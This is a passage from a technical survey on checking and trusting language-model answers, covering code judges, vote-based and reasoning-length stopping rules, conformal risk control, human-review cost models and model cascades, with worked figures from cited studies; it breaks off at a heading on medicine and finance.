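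On 182 LiveCodeBench problems with GPT-5.2, an earlier method that relied on a model's criticism called for changes to already correct programs on an average of 113 problems, while ExeCRE did so on 14. The effect on final accuracy was much smaller. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, unneeded criticism fell from 50 problems to 7, but accuracy rose only from 31.5% to 32.5%, or about two problems. Much of the unneeded criticism must have wasted effort without breaking the program.

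The next table compares ways of deciding whether to trust a reference program written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Programs that were correct but slow counted as correct.

| Method | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Share of right programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model asked for a verdict | 29% | 94% | 45% |
| Small model trained to judge code | 50% | 83% | 65% |
| Average agreement between programs | 45% | 87% | 60% |
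| ExeCRE | 51% | 87% | 69% |

ExeCRE has the best balance by the measure Dong and colleagues chose, which weights the last two columns equally. But it accepted about 7 wrong programs per 100 problems, compared with fewer than 2 for the language model. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong tests might prefer the language model.

The solver's accuracy also matters here, as the formula predicts. Of the reference programs ExeCRE accepted, 88.5% were right when GPT-5.2 wrote them, 69.1% when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did and 50.1% when Llama-3.1-8B did.

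Programs written by one language model may share a mistake, which the Dawid–Skene model does not allow for. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of this by grouping problems by how many different ways the wrong programs failed. When all the wrong programs for a problem behaved identically, ExeCRE accepted a wrong one 10.2% of the time, about the same as when they failed in five or more ways. This result offers limited reassurance because the problems with identical failures had fewer than two wrong programs on average, so the wrong programs could rarely outnumber the right ones. The test also left out every problem on which all ten programs were wrong, where a shared misreading would do the most damage.

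### A code judge that declines

When no tests are available, a development team may ask a second model to judge whether code is good enough to use, but that model can give a confident verdict with no real basis. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) say that useful evidence must be independent of the answer under review and, when the judge is choosing between two candidates, must differ between them.

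MARCH is a published method that splits judging into three roles. One model reads a solution and forms an opinion, a second turns the opinion into separate claims, and a third checks each claim without seeing the first model's reasoning. In one test, MARCH had to pick the correct program from a pair in which the other had a subtle bug. It ran smoothly but declared most pairs equally good. In 77% of comparisons, the claims covered the same questions for both programs, so checking them could not show which program was correct. The third model also agreed with 81% of the claims it checked.

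Aly and colleagues then had the system decline to judge whenever the questions were identical. This needs no answer key and no extra model calls, because the system can compare the questions before it checks any claims. Accuracy rose from 20.7% on all comparisons to 36.9% on the 50.6% that it still judged. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing because a tie counts as a failure. By these figures, declining about 49 of every 100 comparisons lost only about two correct verdicts.

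The same underlying model did far better without the three roles. When prompted directly to pick the correct program, it chose correctly in 73.4% of all comparisons. But its accuracy fell from 94% on easy problems to 45% on hard ones, and its answers didn't indicate which verdicts lacked support. The judges were small Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may generate more useful questions. Even so, a system can check its own records for identical questions before it relies on a verdict.

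## Stopping once the answers stop changing

A system with a budget of 40 samples per question usually draws all 40, even if the first ten agree. A stopping rule ends the process once further attempts seem unlikely to change the answer. The attempts can be independent samples for a vote, repeated solutions in which the model sees its last answer, or provisional answers taken from one long chain of reasoning. In all three cases, a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one, so these rules are better at saving computation than at catching errors.

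### When the vote is settled

With a fixed budget of samples, a system can stop early once the leading answer would win even if every remaining sample went to the runner-up. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, which needs no answer key. Suppose the budget is 40 samples, and after 27 of them the leading answer has 20 votes and the next has 5. The other 13 samples could bring the runner-up to 18 at most, so stopping here gives the same winner as the full vote. The saving is limited, because the system has to draw at least 21 of the 40 samples even if they all agree.

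Accepting a small risk of a different result saves much more. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a rule called Adaptive-Consistency, which runs a quick statistical test after each sample. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes so far for the two leading answers, and let $\theta$ be the share that the current leader would get of the votes for those two if sampling went on forever. The test starts by treating every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Given the votes, the probability that the leader would stay ahead is

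$$P(\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}$$

Sampling stops when this probability passes 95%. If all the samples match, it equals $1 - (1/2)^{v_1+1}$, which is 93.8% after three samples and 96.9% after four, so every question needs at least four samples. If some samples disagree, the leading answer must be ahead by 6–1, 8–2 or 9–3.

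Given the test's starting assumption, 97% is the probability that the leading answer is the model's most likely one, not the probability that it is correct. Suppose a model gets a yes/no question right 40% of the time. Its first four samples all match about 16% of the time, and the test gives 97% whenever they do, even though they match on the wrong answer in 84% of those cases.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared the rule with full votes on 17 datasets, using three models of the time. They allowed up to 40 samples per question, and more for code.

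| Type of task | Accuracy, full vote | Accuracy, stopping early | Samples, full vote | Average samples, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.2% | 73.1% | 40 | 13.8 |
| Commonsense | 66.0% | 65.8% | 40 | 15.8 |
| Symbolic puzzles | 72.8% | 72.8% | 40 | 13.1 |
| Code | 35.2% | 35.6% | 312.5 | 173.6 |

The published figures are a 3.3-fold reduction in samples overall and a 2.4-fold reduction for code. The totals in the table, which an operator's bill depends on, give only a 1.8-fold reduction for code, apparently because the published figures average the ratios from separate datasets.

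The savings also vary with how often a model's samples agree. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 samples on average, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7. On GSM8K, the rule was about three points more accurate than a fixed vote when both averaged ten samples per question, because it took fewer samples on easy questions and more on contested ones. Stopping once the most common answer reached a set share of the votes almost always did worse for the same number of samples. Vote share ignores the number of samples, so two matching answers out of two score the same as 20 out of 20.

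Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever majority voting fails. Ding's simulation used 60% fewer samples and was wrong just as often, which fits this expectation. The test is easy to add to other checks. Saparkhan and colleagues used it as the second stopping condition in their system, which compares two prompting methods.

### A lead of k votes

A simpler rule stops when one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. With two possible answers and independent samples that are each right with probability $p$, the chance that the right answer wins is

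$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

and the average number of samples is

$$\frac{k\,\bigl(2P(\text{right}) - 1\bigr)}{2p - 1}$$

when $p$ is not exactly one half. If $p$ is 0.8, a right vote is four times as likely as a wrong one. A lead of three therefore gives odds of $4^3$, or 64 to 1, that the leader is right.

| Lead required | Right, if $p = 0.8$ | Average samples | Right, if $p = 0.4$ | Average samples |
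|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 | 31% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 | 23% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 | 16% | 13.4 |

At an accuracy of 0.8, stopping at a lead of three gives the right answer 98.5% of the time with about five samples. A fixed vote would need 11 samples to match that. At 0.4, requiring a larger lead takes more samples and makes the result less accurate. The 0.4 column assumes that all the wrong samples give the same answer. If they give different answers, the right one can still win, as in an ordinary vote.

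### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this rule to every step of a very long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

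MAKER used a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for each vote on each move:

1. Give the model the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position.
2. Ask for the next move and the position after it.
3. Discard the response if it runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. Repeat until one response is three votes ahead of any other, then pass its position to the next step.

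If each of $s$ steps is a contest between the right response and one wrong one, the chance of getting them all right is

$$P(\text{no mistakes}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The model got around one in 1,000 responses of ordinary length wrong. At exactly that rate, taking a single response per step would almost certainly fail to complete the task. Requiring a lead of two would raise the chance of success to about 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. Even if one response in 100 were wrong, a lead of four would give a 99% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can handle such long tasks with a little over three responses per step.

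MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake. Most steps needed only three votes, but one took 18. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some responses the model read one of the lists backwards. It put disk 13 on a peg as if disk 14 were on top, but the top disk was disk 2. This misreading produced two wrong responses with the same move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted their votes separately. The correct response eventually won the vote.

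That step broke the formula's assumption that every step is equally hard. If the model got a step right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gave the same wrong answer, that step would have ended the run about 77% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found more steps where the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce. Discarding long and badly formatted responses removed some of these cases. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular.

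The experiment tests whether a model can reliably follow a known procedure. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, which leaves one correct move at each step, and a short ordinary program could solve the same puzzle. Many real tasks have no such strategy, and people may not agree on what counts as one step. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version that breaks problems down itself, and it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly when the voting was strict enough.

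### Asking again until two answers match

Another kind of rule has the model keep answering until two consecutive answers match. The prompt for each new attempt may include the previous answer, so the new answer is not necessarily independent evidence.

*Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a model's earlier answers as hints. If the model first answered 10, the next prompt repeated the question and added that the answer was near 10. If it then answered 8, the next prompt gave both numbers. The experiments used greedy decoding, so without the hints the model would have given almost the same response each time.

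The table compares single answers with hinted ones from the same models and base prompt. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Model and test | One answer | Hints until two answers match | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 82.8% | 85.1% | 2.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MATH | 34.1% | 36.5% | 3.67 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.5% | 2.05 |
| GPT-4, AQuA | 77.5% | 79.9% | 2.29 |
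| GPT-4, MATH | 50.4% | 53.9% | 2.85 |

The paper's summary reports that GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92% to 95.5%, but the 92% comes from an earlier published result. With the same prompt, the method raised accuracy by only 0.6 points and took twice as many calls to the model.

Zheng and colleagues also combined hints with majority voting, using the older text-davinci-003. With ten samples per round and an average of 2.15 rounds, they reached 78.2% on GSM8K. A plain vote over 20 samples reached 77.7%, so the hints added only half a point for about the same number of samples. Zheng and colleagues compare their result with a plain vote over 40 samples, which was about as accurate, and present the method as nearly halving the number of samples.

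Matching answers were a very weak check in some of these experiments. On AQuA, with 40 samples per round, the majority answer was wrong on 41% of questions. The average number of rounds was 2.004, so the second round must have matched the first on at least 99.6% of questions, and nearly every wrong answer passed. A vote over 40 samples is stable even without hints, and the hint pushes the next round towards the same answer.

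Hints can also mislead a model, as Yue and colleagues found when they showed GPT-4 the conflicting answers from a weaker model. Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent this by putting worked examples in the prompt, some with a correct hint and some with a wrong hint that the solution ignored. Averaged over six datasets, text-davinci-003 scored 77.6% without hints, 78.1% when every example had a correct hint, and 79.8% when the examples included both kinds. Seeing only correct hints encouraged the model to repeat whatever hint it got.

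### Rewriting the question

In *Self-Polish*, Xi, Jin and colleagues (2023) had the model rewrite the question between attempts instead of showing it earlier answers. In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many beads Kylie used to make 10 necklaces on Monday, 2 necklaces on Tuesday and 5 bracelets on Wednesday. A necklace takes 20 beads and a bracelet takes 10. The problem also includes an irrelevant detail, that Ada bought 2,000 tomatoes.

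| Version of the problem | Answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 120 |
| Tomatoes removed, necklaces added up to 12 | 155 |
| Each bead count placed next to its item | 290 |
| Necklaces and bracelets replaced by their totals, 240 and 50 beads | 290 |

The last two answers match, so the system returns 290, which is correct. In most experiments, Xi and colleagues allowed only two rewrites and used the last answer if no two consecutive answers matched. With that limit, the system would also have returned 290 here, but without a matching answer to confirm it.

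With direct-answer prompts, the method raised text-davinci-003's average accuracy on five datasets from 36.1% to 42.0%. Much of this gain came from MultiArith, where accuracy rose from 35.1% to 52.9%. With chain-of-thought prompting, the average rose only from 62.6% to 63.7%, and accuracy on MultiArith fell from 90.8% to 88.5%.

Most of the gain came from rewriting the question once. That raised the direct-answer average to 41.7%, and repeating the process until two answers matched added only 0.3 points. With other versions of the rewriting prompt, repetition added between 0.8 and 2.2 points.

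Rewriting can also change what the question means. Xi and colleagues found that accuracy could fall when they allowed too many rewrites. If a rewrite of the bakery problem said that the shelter received a quarter of all 60 rolls, the model could solve the new version correctly every time and settle on 9.

### Fresh attempts and copied ones

How much to trust two matching answers depends on whether the second attempt starts from scratch. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, gives the same wrong answer 20% of the time, and gives a wrong answer that never comes up again the other 10% of the time. If every attempt starts from scratch, the first two answers match 53% of the time, and 92% of those matches are right.

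When the first two differ, the system continues. Let $h$ be the overall chance of stopping on the right answer. After a right answer, the next attempt is like a new start, except that another right answer ends the process. If $x$ is the chance of finishing correctly from there, then $x = h + 0.7(1-x)$, so $x = (h+0.7)/1.7$. After the favoured wrong answer, the same reasoning gives $h/1.2$, and after any other wrong answer the chance is simply $h$. Putting these together,

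$$h = 0.7\cdot\frac{h+0.7}{1.7} + 0.2\cdot\frac{h}{1.2} + 0.1\,h$$

which gives $h \approx 0.90$. The system makes 3.1 attempts on average. A plain vote over three samples would be right only about 82% of the time, because it cannot spend extra attempts on a split. Matches that come after an initial disagreement are right 86% of the time, slightly less than immediate ones.

If the second attempt always copies the first, the system stops after two attempts and is right 70% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. Occasional copying also greatly reduces the benefit of repeated attempts. If each new attempt has a 50% chance of copying the last answer and otherwise answers independently, the final answer is right about 73% of the time.

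An operator can reduce copying from earlier answers by starting a new conversation for each attempt and leaving those answers out. As with voting, this doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

### Twelve rounds of revision

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, studied what happens when models keep revising whether or not their answers have settled. They ran four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B, for 12 turns on each of 50 hard mathematics problems, 50 programming tasks and 50 requests for scientific ideas. From the second turn on, each model received only its previous response and an instruction such as "improve it", not the original task.

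On math problems, the models quickly settled on one line of reasoning, and consecutive responses had nearly the same meaning. Yet most of the new correct solutions appeared between turns 8 and 12. Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the 12 turns, and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. A rule that stopped after two matching answers could have ended many of these runs before the models reached a correct solution.

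Accuracy depended heavily on the instruction. When Javaji and colleagues asked for more detail on each step, Claude reached 76% by the last turn and Llama 82%. Asking for a different method often left accuracy below 20%. This is surprising, since asking for a different method should be better at getting a model out of a fixed line of reasoning.

The mathematics results need some caution. A score of 82% is very high for a small model on such hard problems, especially without being given the question. A Gemini model graded the answers using the correct solution, and its grading may have been too lenient. It gave Llama's reasoning at the last turn an average of only 3.7 out of 10. The study also did not apply a stopping rule or report how often a wrong final answer repeated before it changed, so the effect of stopping early on accuracy is uncertain.

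Programs got worse as models revised them. When models were told to make the code faster, Claude's programs passed the tests 90% of the time on the first turn. The stronger models' pass rates often fell to near zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew more than 40-fold by the end. The programs probably got worse partly because the models lost track of the original task and broke its requirements. For code like this, a system should keep the earliest version that passes the available tests instead of revising until the output stops changing.

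### Ending a long chain of reasoning early

Current reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and they often keep checking a result that no longer changes. Stopping at that point saves tokens within a single sample. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained small open models to do this.

They started with 1,000 recorded solutions to 50 mathematics problems. At up to 40 points in each solution, they cut the reasoning off and asked the model for a short answer. They counted an answer as stable at a given point if it and all the later provisional answers matched the one at the end:

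$$y_j = \prod_{k=j}^{K} E(a_k, a_T)$$

$a_k$ is the provisional answer at point $k$, $K$ is the last point tested before the end, and $a_T$ is the answer at the end. $E$ is 1 if the two answers are mathematically equal and 0 otherwise. The label $y_j$ is therefore 1 only if the answer stays the same from point $j$ on. In one solution, the model reached the correct answer of 107 after 1,235 tokens, changed it to 106, and then went back to 107. The answer became stable after 1,573 tokens.

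Brown and colleagues trained the model to end its reasoning where the label was 1 and to continue where it was 0. A penalty kept the rest of its behaviour close to the original model's. After training, the model stops reasoning on its own, without extra calls or trial answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of closed commercial services cannot use it.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B with a limit of 16,384 tokens. When a response reached the limit, Brown and colleagues prompted the model for its answer.

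| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 94.7% | 4,829 | 2,904 | 40% |
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 94.5% | 2,053 | 1,167 | 43% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 70.4% | 9,024 | 5,750 | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 55.9% | 8,565 | 7,433 | 13% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 93.4% | 90.8% | 7,617 | 4,903 | 36% |
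| Minerva | 48.2% | 44.5% | 6,536 | 3,327 | 49% |

On MATH-500, Settle worked far better than a lower token limit. Cutting the original model off at 4,096 tokens used slightly more tokens on average than Settle but lowered accuracy to 87.7%. DEER, which prompts the model for trial answers during its reasoning and stops when the model is confident in one, came much closer to Settle. It reached 94.8% accuracy with 3,153 tokens, including the trial answers.

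The losses on AMC23 and Minerva suggest that the model sometimes stops too soon on unfamiliar problems. AMC23 has only 40 problems, but the standard setting also lowered accuracy in a separate test on 128 harder problems, from 85.6% to 80.5%. A gentler setting limited the loss to one percentage point, but it saved only about 10% of tokens on MATH-500. An operator therefore has to tune the method on problems as hard as those it will be used on.

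Using fewer tokens does not always save a proportional amount of time, because a few long responses can delay a whole group of requests run together. With one request at a time, the median time fell from 13.3 seconds to 7.7. When the researchers ran 100 problems in groups of 32, the total fell only from 324 seconds to 302.

### Wrong answers settle too

The training labels do not depend on whether an answer is correct. If a model reaches a wrong answer and keeps it to the end, the label at the point where it reached that answer is still "stop." Brown and colleagues argue that this is the right choice, because the rest of the reasoning would use tokens without correcting the mistake. About 3% of their "stop" labels were on wrong answers.

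Some of those labels may also have come too early. The recorded solutions had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and 46% reached it. In these cases, the "final" answer was the model's answer at that limit, so the recording would not show any later correction.

Brown and colleagues report that 88% of Qwen3-4B's solutions on MATH-500 reached a correct answer early and kept it, at a median of 21% of the way through. These figures use the answer key and the whole recorded solution. A system still solving a problem has neither, so it could not detect that it had reached that point.

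The same applies to the savings that Brown and colleagues calculate from these solutions. With the 16,384-token limit, stopping each solution at the first answer that was correct and stayed correct would have cut the average from 4,809 tokens to 2,065. Settle, which can't use that hindsight, averaged 2,904. With the 8,192-token limit, stopping with hindsight also appears to raise accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4%. Much of that rise probably comes from collecting answers from solutions that would otherwise have run out of tokens, since the rise is only 1.4 points with the longer limit.

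A more realistic test is whether the trained model's tendency to stop predicts which correct answers will last. Brown and colleagues compared points where the current answer was correct and the model had written the same number of tokens. The trained model's tendency to stop separated answers that stayed correct from those that later changed with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the original model. This helps save tokens, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust an answer, because the comparison leaves out every answer that was already wrong.

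## Choosing and combining the checks for a given use

Every check accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. To decide whether a check is worth running, an operator has to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost of a question

Let $c$ be coverage and $s$ selective accuracy. If the model calls for one question cost $M$, a human review costs $R$ and an accepted wrong answer costs $L$, then

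$$\text{expected cost} = M + (1-c)R + c(1-s)L$$

Suppose a model call costs $0.02, a review costs $5 and is always right, and a wrong answer costs $100. Accepting every answer from one method with 85% accuracy costs an average of $15.02 per question, of which $0.02 is for the call and $15 is for mistakes. As in the earlier example, the two-method check accepts answers to 68.9% of questions if the errors are independent, including wrong answers to 0.9% of all questions. If the errors overlap, these figures are 81% and 6%.

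| Policy | Wrong answer costs $20 | Wrong answer costs $100 | Wrong answer costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer from one method | $3.02 | $15.02 | $150.02 |
| Two-method check, independent errors | $1.78 | $2.50 | $10.60 |
| Two-method check, overlapping errors | $2.19 | $6.99 | $60.99 |
| Review everything | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

In the middle column, whether the check saves money depends on how correlated the errors are. It costs half as much as reviewing everything if the errors are independent, but $2 more than reviewing everything if they overlap.

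Accepting an answer saves a $5 review but risks a $100 loss, so it pays only if the answer is less than 5% likely to be wrong. Answers that pass the two-method check are wrong 1.3% of the time if the methods' errors are independent and 7.4% of the time if they overlap. The 5% limit also applies to the least certain answers a rule accepts, and an average can hide their higher error rate. For example, about 10% of the answers the eight-out-of-ten rule accepted on StrategyQA were wrong, but the rate was 24% among those with only eight or nine matches.

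The price of a wrong answer is the hardest number to find. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use the same kind of formula with an added price for delay, and estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume a payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, one error per 100 diagnoses, and that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. On those assumptions, one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the average cost per error is $333, though they also give it as about $1,000. Both figures are probably far too low because they leave out the harm to patients who never sue.

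Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, a model scored 92.3%, a medical physicist 91.3% and a radiation oncologist 97.1%. On four of the eight cases the model got wrong, at least one of the two people was also wrong. If reviewers in the cost example erred on 5% of questions, reviewing everything would cost $10 per question. The check with overlapping errors would then cost $7.94 if reviewers erred equally often on all questions, and $11.99 if all their errors fell on the questions the check rejected.

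### Setting a threshold on labelled cases

Published error rates are a poor substitute for rates measured on an operator's own data. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a system for catching left–right mix-ups in radiology reports. The system did much worse on real records, where fewer than 2% of reports contained such a mistake, than on artificial test sets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect reports.

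An operator needs a set of typical questions with known answers. If the true error rate among accepted answers is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The largest error rate plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, roughly $3/n$. Seeing no errors in 3,000 accepted answers is therefore only enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

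A 5% limit takes far less data. Fifty-nine accepted answers with no errors are enough, but a good check can easily fail that test. A check with a true error rate of 1.3% would accept 59 answers without an error only 46% of the time. Allowing two errors in 124 accepted answers gives the same confidence, and the same check would pass 78% of the time.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best-looking one weakens the result. If 20 bad thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

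### Bounding the error among accepted answers

Statisticians have methods for choosing a threshold from data without losing the guarantee, under names such as selective risk control and conformal risk control. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this procedure:

1. Fix the model, the confidence score and a list of thresholds.
2. Start with the strictest threshold. Count the accepted answers in the labelled set and how many are wrong.
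3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. If the limit is within the target, move to the next threshold. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

Because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, trying more of them does not raise the limit on the risk of choosing a bad one. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is no higher than the error rate allowed for a single test.

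The limit depends heavily on how it is calculated. Kotte's simplest formula adds $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of a false guarantee. With $\delta = 0.1$ and no errors in 3,000 answers, it gives a limit of 2.2%, more than 20 times the exact figure for answers that are simply right or wrong. But the formula also handles partial credit.

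No calculation can rescue a model that is wrong too often. If a fraction $e$ of its answers are wrong and the target is $\alpha$, the system must reject at least

$$\frac{e-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of all questions, even with a perfect check that rejects only wrong answers. For a model that is wrong 15% of the time and a 5% target, the minimum is 10.5%. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The best of three methods could certify only 80 of them, mostly because the models' error rates were far above the targets. All 80 met their targets on the test data.

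Some published rules for setting an acceptance threshold give weaker protection than they appear to. The error rate among accepted answers can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, since each newly accepted answer may be right or wrong. A rule that picks the loosest threshold that looks safe may therefore pick one that looks safe only by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact case in which an earlier rule of this kind misses its target. The paper's replacement rule first certifies a safe threshold on separate data, then loosens it by a limited number of steps. When the safe threshold has little margin, the method can hardly loosen it. The guarantee is also an average over many possible labelled sets, so the error rate at a particular threshold can still exceed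 the target.

An average over questions can be just as misleading. Suppose 90% of accepted answers are to easy questions and 1% of those are wrong, while 41% of the accepted answers to hard questions are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, which meets a 5% target, but the rate is much higher for anyone who asks mostly hard questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that more data does not fix this, because the guarantee covers only the average. Setting a separate threshold for each group would fix it, but each group then needs enough labelled cases of its own.

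### When the guarantee no longer applies

These methods assume that the labelled questions and the future ones come from the same source, and that the system stays the same. Kotte broke the first assumption by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not help, because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new questions and the target was 10%.

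The second assumption no longer holds after a model update. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which tested models on medical studies, warns that performance may change substantially between versions. The old test results describe only the previous model, even if the new one is better on average.

A change in the questions costs much more to repair than a model update. After a model update, the operator can reuse the labelled questions, and running 3,000 of them through the two-method check costs $120 at the example's prices. If the questions change, the operator needs new labels, and 3,000 reviews cost $15,000.

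Reviewers won't notice the problem in ordinary operation because they see only the rejected questions. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a cascade of two models and a human expert that adjusts its thresholds using the expert's answers. But the expert answers only when the system abstains, so the system gets no corrections for wrong answers it accepts. An operator can estimate how common these errors are by having reviewers audit a random sample of accepted answers. In the example with independent errors, auditing one in 50 would add about 7 cents per question. It would take about 3,000 accepted answers to reach 59 audits, which would be enough to support a 5% limit on the error rate among accepted answers if none of the 59 were wrong.

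A change in how often the model agrees with itself is a warning sign that needs no labels. In *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, Nowak (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed number of calls between questions and repeats when measuring this agreement rate on yes/no questions. For 10,000 calls, the suggested split is about 63 questions with 160 repeats each. Accuracy can still fall while the agreement rate stays stable.

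### Which check to run first

If an answer must pass every check, the order of the checks affects only the cost and the delay, not which answers get through. Suppose one check costs 2 cents and rejects 20% of answers, and another costs 50 cents and rejects 40%, independently of the first. Running the cheaper check first costs an average of 42 cents per answer, compared with 51 cents if it runs second. In general, the check with the lowest cost per rejected answer should go first.

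Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, measured the savings from rechecking flagged cases. They had models search 1,000 old radiology reports for errors. A single prompt flagged 192 reports, of which 12 contained real errors. A three-stage version removed irrelevant text, looked for errors and then rechecked only the possible errors it had found. It flagged 88 reports, of which 14 contained real errors. At $3 per human review, the total cost fell from $585.66 to $269.52, including less than $10 for the models in each case. Reviewers looked only at flagged reports, so the number of errors that both versions missed is unknown.

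Adding a check helps much less if it misses the same errors as the earlier checks. In the example with overlapping errors, the two-method check accepts 75 right answers and 6 wrong ones per 100 questions, at $6.99 per question. Suppose the system then runs a learned checker on those 81 answers, at 2 cents each, and the checker accepts 95% of the right ones.

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Still accepted, per 100 questions | Cost per question |
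|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | $2.06 |
| 80% | 4.8 | $6.05 |
| 100% | 6 | $7.19 |

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers in general may accept 80% of these, because they have already got past two methods. The system would then still cost more than reviewing everything. If the checker accepts all of them, the third check only adds to the cost by sending right answers to reviewers.

Shared errors also limit what a cascade can save. Let $d$ be the share of questions that the small model passes on, $D$ indicate that it passes on a question, and $E$ indicate that a model gets the question wrong. Zellinger and Thomson give the cascade's error rate as

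$$(1-d)\,e_{\text{small}} + d\,e_{\text{large}} + \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_{\text{large}}) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_{\text{small}})$$

The first two terms are the error rate if the small model passed on questions at random. Each covariance measures how much more often a model's errors fall on the passed-on questions than chance would predict. Suppose the small model is wrong on 30 of 100 questions and passes 40 to the large model, including 24 of those it got wrong. The large model alone would be wrong on 10. If its errors were spread evenly, the cascade would make 6 + 4 = 10 errors, the same number as the large model alone, with 40 calls to the large model instead of 100. But hard questions are usually hard for both models. If 8 of the large model's 10 errors are among the passed-on questions, the cascade makes 6 + 8 = 14 errors. At $100 per mistake, the four extra errors cost an average of $4 per question.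 If each call to the large model costs 2 cents, the cascade saves about a cent per question.

Their experiment on the hardest problems in MATH fits this. Sending everything to Qwen3-235B generally beat a cascade once a mistake cost more than 10 cents, if delay cost nothing. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama-3.1-405B, a weaker model that was unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. (Llama-3.1-405B also graded the answers for the experiment, although it had the correct solutions in front of it when it did so.)

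Sometimes it is better to abstain without calling the large model. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, let the small model abstain when its confidence was very low, since the large model would probably have abstained too. On average across six benchmarks, this cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% but raised abstentions by 4.1%. Early abstention suits systems where model calls are expensive and abstentions are cheap. It is less suitable when, for example, each abstention leads to a $5 review and a model call costs 2 cents, because one extra review per 100 questions then costs more than two extra calls on every question.

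### Waiting for the answer

Samples and prompting methods can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest, but in a cascade the waiting times add up. When Zellinger and Thomson priced delay at $10 a minute, the cost of a mistake at which the large model alone generally became the better choice rose from 10 cents to about $1,000.

How much delay is acceptable depends on the use. *RadCoT*, a step-by-step prompting method for finding errors in radiology reports, adds about 7 seconds per report with GPT-4o. Its developers consider that acceptable for a check before the radiologist signs a report, but less suitable during live dictation. At $10 a minute, a 7-second delay costs $1.17, as much as nearly 60 model calls in the example. Human review can take hours, which is too long for a customer waiting in a chat.

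### Results from medicine and finance

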